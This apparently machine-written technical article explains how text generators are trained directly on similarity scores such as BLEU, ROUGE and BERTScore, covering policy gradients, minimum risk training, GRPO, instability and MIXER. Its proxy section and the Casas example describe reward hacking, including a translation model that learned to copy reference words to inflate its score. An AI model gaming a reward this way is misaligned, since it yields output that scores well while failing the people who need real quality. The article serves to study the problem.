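# Training text generators directly on a similarity score: instability, fine-tuning after pretraining, and gaming of the score

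## Text generators, cross-entropy training and similarity scores

A text generator is a model that produces text from an input, such as a translation from a foreign sentence, a summary from an article, or a caption from an image. Developers usually train one on inputs paired with references, which are human-written or otherwise trusted texts that would make good outputs. They then judge the trained model with a similarity score, also called a metric, which is a number that measures how closely its outputs resemble the references. The best-known such score is BLEU, from machine translation.

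Since about 2015, researchers have also trained generators directly on a similarity score. Doing this from the start usually fails or is unstable, so practitioners begin with cross-entropy training, the conventional method, and train on the score only for a short later phase. The score is also a stand-in for quality, so training on it can lead a generator to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Both problems arise from how generators produce text and what the scores measure.

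### Token-by-token generation and the cross-entropy loss

A text generator produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens generated so far. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The most probable next token can lead to an improbable sentence, so many systems instead use beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends each of them.

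The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cross-entropy training, also called maximum likelihood, adjusts the model so that this product is high for the reference. For a reference with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the loss to be minimised is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Each token in the reference adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The loss changes smoothly as the model's parameters change, so a computer can calculate its gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. Every token in every reference contributes to the gradient, which makes training stable and efficient.

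Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, make two criticisms of cross-entropy training. They call one exposure bias. The tokens before position $t$ always come from the reference during training, but from the model during use. Suppose the model drops a word and writes "the cat on". It was trained only to continue correct text, so it is more likely to make another mistake after this fragment, and errors accumulate along the sentence.

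Ranzato and colleagues show that feeding the model some of its own predictions during training, while keeping the reference as the target, is only a partial remedy. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the model is trained to produce "walk" again. A target fixed position by position can be wrong once the output departs from the reference, whereas a score for the finished text does not depend on the two staying aligned.

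Another complaint about cross-entropy training is that its loss differs from the measure researchers use to judge the model, which is BLEU or a similar score computed on complete outputs. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the reference tokens, so the loss at a given position is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a good synonym or to nonsense. Training on BLEU directly would remove this mismatch, but BLEU is a count of matches in a finished text. A tiny change to the parameters either leaves that text unchanged or swaps one word for another, so the count has no useful gradient. The usual solution is a policy gradient, a method that samples outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

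### Scores that count shared word sequences

In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed the "bilingual evaluation understudy" score as a cheap substitute for human judges, on the principle that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional one. The score counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. To stop repetition from inflating this share, a clipping rule counts each n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", which contains "the" twice, an output of "the" repeated seven times has a $p_1$ of 2/7 rather than 7/7.

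Clipping does nothing about outputs that are too short. The output "the cat" matches perfectly on single words and on its one word pair. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output length $c$ and the reference length $r$:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

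The exponential of the averaged logarithms is the geometric mean of the four precisions. For "the cat" the penalty is $e^{1-6/2}$, or about 0.14. A score of 1 requires an output practically identical to a reference, so even a competent human translator will usually score below 1.

The designers chose precision over recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers, because they wanted to allow for several references at once. If three translators write "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the highest recall is "I always invariably perpetually do". Summarisation researchers made the opposite choice. Their standard metric, ROUGE, is in its basic form the recall of n-grams:

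$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that the output matches}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}.$$

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts adjacent pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Adding words to an output can never lower recall, so recall-only ROUGE needs a length limit or a precision term.

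Counting matches can miss differences in meaning. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". The output "the cat is on the mat" is a fair paraphrase, while "the cat sat on the hat" puts the cat in the wrong place. All three texts have six words, so the brevity penalty is 1 for both outputs.

| | "the cat is on the mat" | "the cat sat on the hat" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 5/6 | 5/6 |
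| Word pairs matched | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Triples matched | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Runs of four matched | 0/3 | 2/3 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0 | 0.76 |
| BLEU, add-one smoothing | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-1 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| ROUGE-2 | 3/5 | 4/5 |

Each output differs from the reference by one word, and their scores differ because of that word's position, since the calculation doesn't take meaning into account. "Is" comes in the middle of the sentence and keeps two pairs, three triples and all three runs of four from matching, while "hat" comes at the end and affects only one of each.

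The zero arises because BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero whenever any of its factors is zero. According to the documentation of NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, its sentence-level BLEU returns 0 when the output has no match at some n-gram length. Papineni and colleagues knew of this and considered it harmless, since they pooled the counts over a whole test corpus, where a precision of exactly zero should almost never occur. But during training each sampled output needs its own score, and if a dozen outputs of varying quality all receive 0, the score gives no reason to favour any of them.

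Smoothing replaces this zero with a graded score. A common version adds 1 to the matches and to the total for pairs, triples and runs of four. The paraphrase then has precisions of 5/6, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and its BLEU rises from 0 to about 0.49. The wrong sentence rises from 0.76 to about 0.80, so it still scores higher than the paraphrase. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses BLEU as a reward for large language models, also applies smoothing to avoid zero scores.

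### Scores that compare meaning

Other metrics replace exact matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, describe a standard way to make one for a sentence. BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text, computes a vector for each token in its context, and the average of those vectors is the sentence embedding. Averages from an unmodified BERT serve poorly for this purpose, so Reimers and Gurevych train the network further on labelled sentence pairs. The similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

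$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and can fall as low as −1. SimiLe, a score that researchers used to train translation models in 2019, builds on a cosine of this kind. A single vector for the whole sentence leaves room for paraphrase, at the price of squeezing every detail, "mat" or "hat" included, into one average.

BERTScore keeps the tokens apart. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compute an embedding for every token and match each one to the most similar token in the other text. With all vectors scaled to length 1, so that a product of two vectors is their cosine, a reference with token embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and an output with token embeddings $b_1, \dots, b_n$ have

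$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \, (a_i \cdot b_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} \, (a_i \cdot b_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

This computes recall, like ROUGE, and precision, like BLEU, but gives partial credit where they require exact matches. The motivating example is the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the former shares more words with the reference. Token embeddings can give "imported" credit for matching "foreign", but they don't guarantee that the true sentence about the cat will score higher. That depends largely on whether the network places "is" nearer to "sat" than it places "hat" to "mat", and nothing in the formula ensures that it does.

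Learned metrics fit the score to human judgments. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) feeds the reference and the output into BERT together and trains it to predict the rating a person gave the output. Human ratings are scarce, often a few thousand examples, so BLEURT first trains the network on about 6.5 million synthetic pairs, made from Wikipedia sentences by masking and refilling words, translating into another language and back, and deleting words at random. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also takes the source text as input, so it can compare a translation with the original as well as with a reference translation. One version of COMET predicts how much editing a person would need to do to correct the output. Another predicts a score based on annotated errors, in which a major error counts five times as much as a minor one.

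*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classifies similarity scores by whether they are trained on human ratings. BLEU and BERTScore match tokens by a fixed rule and use no human ratings, while BLEURT and COMET are regressions on ratings. A regression can learn aspects of quality that no one thought to write into a formula, but its predictions may be unreliable for text unlike anything the raters judged.

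### The score as a proxy

Sellam and colleagues describe automatic metrics as "an acceptable proxy for quality". A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. People want faithful, readable translations, but having human judges rate millions of training samples would cost far too much, so developers use a metric instead.

What makes a proxy acceptable is usually a correlation. Researchers collect outputs from existing systems, have people rate them, and check that the metric ranks them in much the same way. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this practice into a definition. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy, and let the base policy be the behaviour of some starting system, such as the texts an ordinary generator produces. The proxy is $r$-correlated if, over that behaviour,

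$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \mu_{\tilde{R}}}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations under the base policy. Reward hacking, or gaming the score, occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy had it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) works from the same definition.

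The definition requires a correlation only on outputs that the base system, the one training starts from, tends to produce. Elsewhere, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount. Even among ordinary outputs, selecting for a high score weakens the agreement, because the top scorers are partly those that are good and partly those that the metric overrates. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, an output three standard deviations above average in score is, on average, only one and a half above average in quality, so selection still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests.

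Unlike selection, training changes which outputs the generator produces. It can move them into regions where no one has checked the metric against human ratings, and where the correlation between the two may be zero or negative. Sellam and colleagues warned of a milder form of this problem, which they called "quality drifts", where a metric fitted to ratings from 2015 may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. Those systems had merely improved, whereas a generator trained on the metric drifts specifically towards whatever the metric overrates.

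BLEU's designers relied on a similar assumption. They acknowledged that their score could be badly wrong on single sentences, such as when an output has "East Asian economy" and every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that such errors cancel out because the metric treats all systems alike. This argument holds for systems built without regard to the metric, but when BLEU is the training reward, its errors no longer cancel out because they favour some outputs over others in every update.

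Checking the result with a different metric is a weaker precaution than it appears. A second metric helps only if it does not share the first one's errors, and neural metrics for translation tend to have similar architectures and training data. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases in which the same or a related metric both shapes the outputs and evaluates them.

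It therefore matters both how well the score agreed with people before training and how far training moves the generator from its starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of this. They show that optimising the proxy minus a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty can be smaller if the proxy and the true reward were more strongly correlated to begin with.

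## How a similarity score becomes a training signal, and why training is unstable

BLEU has no useful gradient because it counts matches in a finished text made of discrete words. In *Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score*, Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov (2017) show that the discrete words are a bigger obstacle than the counting. They rewrite BLEU's counts as sums and products of matrices in which each row represents a position in the text, with a 1 for the word at that position and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. This formula can be differentiated, but the gradient can't be used to adjust the text because a position can't hold slightly more of one word and slightly less of another.

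Policy gradient methods avoid the problem by averaging the score over all the texts the model might produce. Suppose that, for some input, a model can produce only four outputs, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 and scores 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.90. Greedy decoding returns A, which scores 0.30, and still returns A if training lowers A's probability to 0.69. The expected reward, which is the average score weighted by probability, is 0.288 and changes smoothly with the probabilities. Training should make D more common, since it is by far the best output and the model almost never produces it.

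### The policy gradient

Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the score of that output, which now serves as the reward. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y).$$

The score of a fixed text does not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y).$$

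No derivative of the score appears here, but the sum runs over every possible text, which is far too many to compute. Sampling can estimate such a sum if each term contains the probability of its text as a factor. The identity $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$ supplies that factor:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) \right].$$

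The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs. A program can therefore sample $N$ outputs, score each one, and compute

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(y_i)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_i).$$

This is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches equals the true gradient.

Cross-entropy training raises the log-probability of the reference. REINFORCE amounts to the same training on the model's own samples, with each sample weighted by its score. Ranzato and colleagues describe the sampled word as a surrogate target.

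### Baselines

In the four-output case, suppose the model's parameters are four numbers called logits. A softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exact gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit of output $k$ is $p_k (r_k - J)$. The table compares this gradient with the update that a single sample makes to its own logit.

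| Output | Probability | Score | Exact gradient | Update if sampled, no baseline | Update if sampled, baseline 0.288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.0084 | 0.090 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0024 | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.0169 | 0.091 | −0.171 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0061 | 0.891 | 0.606 |

D scores three times as high as A, but the model produces A seventy times as often, so A has the larger exact gradient. Even without sampling noise, training would at first raise A's logit faster than D's.

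Plain REINFORCE has a further problem. BLEU is never negative, so every sampled output with a positive score gains, including C, whose exact gradient is negative. C loses ground over time only because the other outputs gain more when the model samples them. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a typical reward, from each score:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(r(y_i) - b\right) \nabla \log p_\theta(y_i).$$

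The subtraction leaves the estimate unbiased as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output. Probabilities always sum to one, so the baseline contributes nothing on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) \right] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

With a baseline of 0.288, sampling C lowers its logit, and sampling A or B changes the logits very little. The baseline reduces the variance of a single-sample gradient, summed over the four logits, by 77%. The typical error of one sample is still about five times the size of the exact gradient, compared with ten times without the baseline.

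D appears in 7.7% of batches of eight samples, since $1 - 0.99^8 = 0.077$. In all other batches, REINFORCE without a baseline lowers D's logit by 0.0028 on average, because raising the other outputs' probabilities lowers D's. With the baseline, the average change in those batches is close to zero. The estimate is correct on average only because the rare batches that contain D raise its logit by more than ten times the exact gradient.

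The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards. Ranzato and colleagues instead use a linear regression to predict the reward from the generator's internal state, so the baseline can vary with the input and the position in the text. Self-critical training, developed for image captioning, uses the score of the model's own greedy output as the baseline. In the four-output case, that baseline is A's score of 0.30, so sampling A or B has no effect, and the model learns only from outputs that score higher or lower.

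Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much a baseline helps. They took a German–English model trained on data from the WMT15 translation competition and adapted it to TED talk subtitles using only BLEU rewards. The model's BLEU score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 20.4 to 22.6 with plain policy gradient training and to 24.5 with a running-average baseline. Rescaling the rewards to run from −0.5 to 0.5 instead gave 23.5, so part of the baseline's benefit seems to come from allowing negative updates. Cross-entropy training on the talks' reference translations reached 29.4. When the model had already trained on the talks, the baseline raised BLEU only from 34.1 to 34.4.

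### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training compares several candidates for the same input. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it from older statistical translation systems. For each source sentence, they sample up to 100 translations from the model, remove duplicates, and add the reference translation. They then rescale the probabilities over this candidate set $S$ so that they sum to one:

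$$Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y')^\alpha}.$$

Training lowers the expected cost $\sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,(1 - r(y))$, where $r$ is smoothed sentence-level BLEU. This moves the parameters in the direction

$$\alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y) \left( r(y) - \bar{r}_Q \right) \nabla \log p_\theta(y), \qquad \bar{r}_Q = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, r(y),$$

so the average score of the candidates acts as a built-in baseline.

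The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much more weight $Q$ gives to the more probable candidates. Whole sentences can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so at $\alpha = 1$ one candidate may receive nearly all the weight. At $\alpha = 0.005$, a candidate that is a billion times as probable as another gets only about 11% more weight. Shen and colleagues found that this value worked best. BLEU fell sharply at 0.1, and results were also worse at 0.0001.

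Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that an exponent below 1 gives improbable outputs more influence, which may speed up learning, but that the gradient vanishes as $\alpha$ approaches zero. In the four-output case, with all four outputs as candidates and $\alpha = 0.5$, the gradient on D's logit is 0.0178, almost three times its value under the policy gradient, while the gradients on A and B are practically zero. At $\alpha = 0.005$, the gradient on D falls to 0.0006. Choshen and colleagues also prove that minimum risk training does not maximise the expected reward.

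Minimum risk training nevertheless worked well in practice. Starting from a model trained with cross-entropy, Shen and colleagues raised BLEU on their Chinese–English validation set from 30.5 to 36.7. Two people compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and cross-entropy training in about 23%. For English–French and English–German, BLEU rose by only about 1.5 points each. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted a model to TED talks, minimum risk training reached 27.1 BLEU with only five samples per sentence, compared with 24.5 for the policy gradient with a running-average baseline.

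### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, also samples several outputs for each input, but it keeps the policy gradient and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, use it to train large language models to translate. For a group of $G$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_G$, the advantage of output $k$ is

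$$A_k = \frac{r(y_k) - \text{mean}(r(y_1), \dots, r(y_G))}{\text{std}(r(y_1), \dots, r(y_G))},$$

and training maximises the average over inputs of

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{k=1}^{G} \left[ \min\left( \rho_k A_k,\; \text{clip}(\rho_k, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_k \right) - \beta D_k \right], \qquad \rho_k = \frac{p_\theta(y_k)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_k)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the samples, and the clip function keeps $\rho_k$ between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues sample eight outputs per input and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Once a good output is 20% more probable than it was at sampling time, raising its probability further brings no gain. The same applies to lowering the probability of a bad output once it has fallen by 20%. Clipping therefore limits how much the model can change on one set of samples.

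The term $D_k$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With $p_0$ for the model at the start of score-based training,

$$D_k = \frac{p_0(y_k)}{p_\theta(y_k)} - \log \frac{p_0(y_k)}{p_\theta(y_k)} - 1.$$

This is zero when the two models give the output the same probability and positive otherwise. Averaged over the current model's outputs, it equals the divergence between the current model and the starting model. The KL penalty therefore limits the model's total distance from the start, whereas clipping limits each step. It should also make gaming harder, since the score is most trustworthy on outputs like those of the starting model. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight $\beta$ to just 0.01, so even for an output that has become a million times more probable, the penalty is only about 0.13.

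Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard inputs on the same scale, but it discards information about the size of the differences in score. Suppose a group of eight in the toy case contains seven outputs that score 0.30, and the eighth is D. D's advantage is 2.65, and each of the others has −0.38. If the eighth is C instead, its advantage is −2.65, and each of the others has 0.38. The advantages of D and C are equally large, even though D scores 0.60 above the rest and C only 0.20 below. A gap of 0.001 would produce the same advantages, so GRPO can turn a meaningless difference in score into a full-sized update.

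### Five causes of instability

The most severe problem is that an untrained generator receives almost no reward. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word sequences. If the model samples words uniformly at random and the reference has ten different words, only about 1% of these sequences contain any of them. The other 99% score zero on BLEU, even with the smoothing of pairs and longer runs described above. A batch in which every reward is zero produces no update, and a baseline cannot help because the rewards are all the same.

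The remedy is to train the model with cross-entropy first. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the effect with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words at each step. It is about 10,000 for a random model and 50 for one of their trained models. They could not get REINFORCE to converge from a random start, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer also write that all the methods they tested would fail from one. Shen and colleagues report only that minimum risk training takes much longer from random parameters. Their method may work better from a random start because it adds the reference to every candidate set, which guarantees one high-scoring output.

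RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* considers another way to supply good outputs, by training the model on the references as if it had sampled them. Each reference has a BLEU of 1 against itself, so all the rewards are equal and the method reduces to cross-entropy training. A warm start can therefore be seen as policy gradient training on examples with the highest possible reward.

Noise remains a problem after a warm start. Baselines and larger numbers of samples reduce it, and a low learning rate limits the effect of any single bad estimate. Zhukov and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for REINFORCE than for cross-entropy training. These measures do less to help the model learn good outputs that it rarely samples. Choshen and colleagues note that translation researchers typically draw between 1 and 20 samples at a time and train for at most 100 passes over the data, so the model seldom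 tries more than a few different tokens in the same context.

Raising the sampling temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes rare outputs more common. In the toy case, a temperature of 1.2 raises the chance of seeing D in a batch of eight from 7.7% to about 14%. But a higher temperature also produces more bad outputs. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's adaptation to TED talks, plain policy gradient training did worse as the temperature rose, reaching 23.8 BLEU at 0.8, 22.6 at the normal temperature of 1, and 21.6 at 1.2.

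A third cause is that a single score covers the whole sentence. The output "the cat sat on the hat" has a BLEU of 0.76 against "the cat sat on the mat", and REINFORCE applies that 0.76 to "hat" just as it does to "cat". The model can learn over many samples that sentences with "mat" score higher, but each sample gives little information about which word lowered the score. One remedy is to complete the sentence several times after a given word and average the scores, which shows how good that word was but requires many more samples.

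Actor-critic methods instead train a second network, the critic, to predict this. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (Dai, Xie and Hovy, 2018) describes a version in which the critic estimates, for every possible next token, how much score the rest of the text will add. The critic can use the reference, which makes its task easier than the generator's. The generator, or actor, then adjusts the probabilities of all tokens at each position using these estimates, so it does not have to rely on the one token it sampled.

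The critic reduces noise but adds instability, because its errors affect the generator's training and its estimates go out of date as the generator changes. Dai and colleagues had to pretrain the generator with cross-entropy, and then pretrain the critic. They also kept a small cross-entropy term in the loss, computed the critic's training targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic, and penalised large differences between its estimates for different tokens. They tested the last two measures in a variant that also rewards the generator for keeping its probabilities spread out. The variant's best validation score was 29.4 BLEU, compared with 28.1 for cross-entropy training. Its score fell to 27.4 without the slowly updated copy, and some runs diverged without the penalty. On the test set, standard actor-critic training averaged 28.0 over nine runs, and cross-entropy training averaged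 27.0.

Ties between outputs, such as the many zeros that unsmoothed BLEU gives, are a separate problem. In the toy case, A and B tie at 0.30, and 43% of groups of eight contain only those two outputs. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, because every output's score equals the group average. Smoothing breaks some of these ties, and embedding-based scores break more because they vary continuously. The choice of training data also matters. Liu and colleagues train only on language pairs for which the starting model's BLEU is between 1 and 20, to exclude those that are too easy or too hard for it.

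Finally, score-based training samples each batch from the updated model, so a bad update also affects the next batch. This does not happen in cross-entropy training, where the references stay fixed. If a few unlucky batches halve D's probability to 0.5%, the chance of seeing D in the next batch also falls by about half, to 3.9%, so the model is less likely to correct the mistake. Clipping, the KL penalty and a continuing cross-entropy term all slow this drift.

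Reward augmented maximum likelihood, a method from 2016, removes the drift by fixing the target in advance. It gives each output a target probability proportional to $\exp(r(y)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the target favours high scores, and trains the model to match it. With $\tau = 0.2$, the target in the toy case gives D a probability of 89%. Dai and colleagues describe this method as much more stable than optimising the score directly, and it needs no pretraining. In their translation tests, the method scored 27.7, between cross-entropy training and actor-critic. But sampling from the target is difficult, so practitioners have to approximate it.

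### Differentiable versions of BLEU

Sampling noise would disappear if BLEU had a gradient. Several researchers have tried to give it one by replacing the chosen words with the model's probabilities. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.9 at one position and "cat" a probability of 0.6 at the next, the word pair "the cat" counts as $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ of a match. Raising the probability of "cat" to 0.61 raises the count to 0.549, so the count now has a gradient.

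Zhukov and colleagues build their objective from these soft counts. They also soften BLEU's clipping rule by dividing each match by one plus the expected number of other copies in the output. They intend the result as a lower bound on expected BLEU. For a single n-gram length, if no word occurs twice in the reference, the bound becomes exact once the model is certain of every word. For the full score, however, the bound is a product that can't exceed 1, minus 1. It is therefore never above zero and holds trivially for any model, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

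*Optimizing BLEU Scores for Improving Text Generation* (Liu, 2019), a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, replicates a related method called Differentiable Expected BLEU (DEBLEU). The model receives its own soft outputs as input for the next step, and errors in these outputs accumulate and make training unstable. DEBLEU therefore starts by replacing some of the soft outputs with the correct reference words, then gradually stops doing so. Liu, like Zhukov and colleagues, started from models trained with cross-entropy. The table gives both studies' BLEU scores on test data.

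| Experiment | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | Differentiable BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhukov and colleagues, German–English talks, greedy decoding | 26.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Same, beam search | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.1 |
| Zhukov and colleagues, larger German–English set, greedy decoding | 17.1 | not tested | 18.7 |
| Same, beam search | 19.2 | not tested | 19.0 |
| Liu, German–English talks, beam search | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.1 |
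| Liu, English–French talks, beam search | 38.1 | 39.5 | 39.7 |

The differentiable versions did slightly better than the policy gradient wherever the two were compared, and Liu found DEBLEU about twice as fast to train. But the gains are small, and on the larger German–English set the advantage over cross-entropy disappeared with beam search, which seems to provide some of the same benefit as the new objective.

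Casas, Fonollosa and Costa-jussà (2018), in *A Differentiable BLEU Loss. Analysis and First Results*, had much less success. They developed soft versions of BLEU and GLEU, a similar score that takes the lower of precision and recall. Unlike Zhukov and colleagues, they included the brevity penalty. They first trained a model from scratch to reproduce a fixed sequence of tokens. The GLEU version succeeded with ten tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000, but failed when either number grew. The BLEU version never reached 40 out of 100 on this simple task. When the task was to reverse a sentence, the score stayed near zero throughout training on BLEU, while standard cross-entropy training was almost perfect.

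Their explanation is that soft counting rewards an output word for matching any word in the reference. This pulls each position towards all the reference words at once, so it settles on a blend of them. In a two-position example with the reference 0, 1, the combined gradient pushes both positions towards 0.5. A blend can earn partial credit under the soft score, but decoding has to choose actual words, and the soft score differs more from real BLEU when the model is less certain. A model trained with cross-entropy already assigns high probability to particular words at most positions, which may be why Zhukov et al. and Liu got better results.

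Casas and colleagues also found an early case of a model gaming the score. Cross-entropy checks each position for the correct word, so seeing the earlier reference words during training does not reveal the answer. GLEU counts matches anywhere in the sentence, so their translation model learned to output the reference word it had just seen. For "the cat sat on the mat", this reproduces most of the reference one position late and scores very well. At test time there was no reference to copy, so the translations were very poor.

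*Don't Take It Literally* (2021) partly addresses the blending problem. Its loss also lets an n-gram from the reference match at any position in the output, but it gives most weight to the positions where the match is already probable. When the n-gram is the entire reference, only one position is possible, and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

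## Pretraining first, then a short phase on BLEU: MIXER, 2015, and Google Translate, 2016

Most researchers who wanted to train on BLEU kept the policy gradient but started from a pretrained model. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, published an algorithm called MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), which trains a model with cross-entropy and then gradually shifts to training it on the score. A year later, Google tried a similar second phase on a neural network for Google Translate and asked people to rate the translations. The second phase clearly raised BLEU on one of two language pairs, but the raters saw no improvement on that pair.

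### From references to samples, by degrees

REINFORCE failed to converge from a random start, and Ranzato and colleagues found that adding cross-entropy to the loss solved this only if they also used a gradual schedule. They therefore began with plain cross-entropy training, for 20 epochs (passes over the training data) on headlines and image captions and 25 on translation.

The drop in perplexity described above, from about 10,000 to about 50, raises the chance of sampling two given words in a row from roughly 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2,500. A two-word match is the minimum needed to earn any reward from ROUGE-2. The real chance is higher, because a trained model is nearly certain of some words and a pair can match anywhere in the reference.

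For the next five epochs, the model still trains with cross-entropy on most of each text and uses REINFORCE only for the last two words of a headline or caption, or the last three of a translation. If the reference caption were "the cat sat on the mat", the model would read "the cat sat on" from the reference, as in ordinary training, and then sample two words of its own. If it sampled "the hat" and scored poorly, REINFORCE would lower the probability of only those two words. This eases the problem of having a single score for a whole sentence.

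Every five epochs, the sampled part grows by two or three words, until the model writes the whole text. Ranzato and colleagues capped headlines at 15 words and translations at 25, so the full schedule takes about 35 epochs for headlines and 40 for translations. This is longer than the pretraining, and short second phases came with later systems.

The gradual schedule may matter less than the pretraining. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a pretrained model with REINFORCE on the same translation data, without the schedule. They reached 20.92 BLEU with greedy decoding, against 20.73 for MIXER. Their model started 1.6 points ahead of MIXER's, so it gained less, but training did not fail. Ranzato and colleagues wrote that the gradual schedule was important on every task they tried, though the outright failures they described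 began from random parameters.

### MIXER's gains over cross-entropy

Ranzato and colleagues tested MIXER on small recurrent networks, which generate text one word at a time while updating an internal state. One network, trained on about 179,000 examples, wrote a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Another, trained on about 153,000 sentence pairs, translated German subtitles of TED talks into English. A third captioned photographs. The table gives test scores with greedy decoding.

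| Task and score | Cross-entropy | Own predictions as input | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

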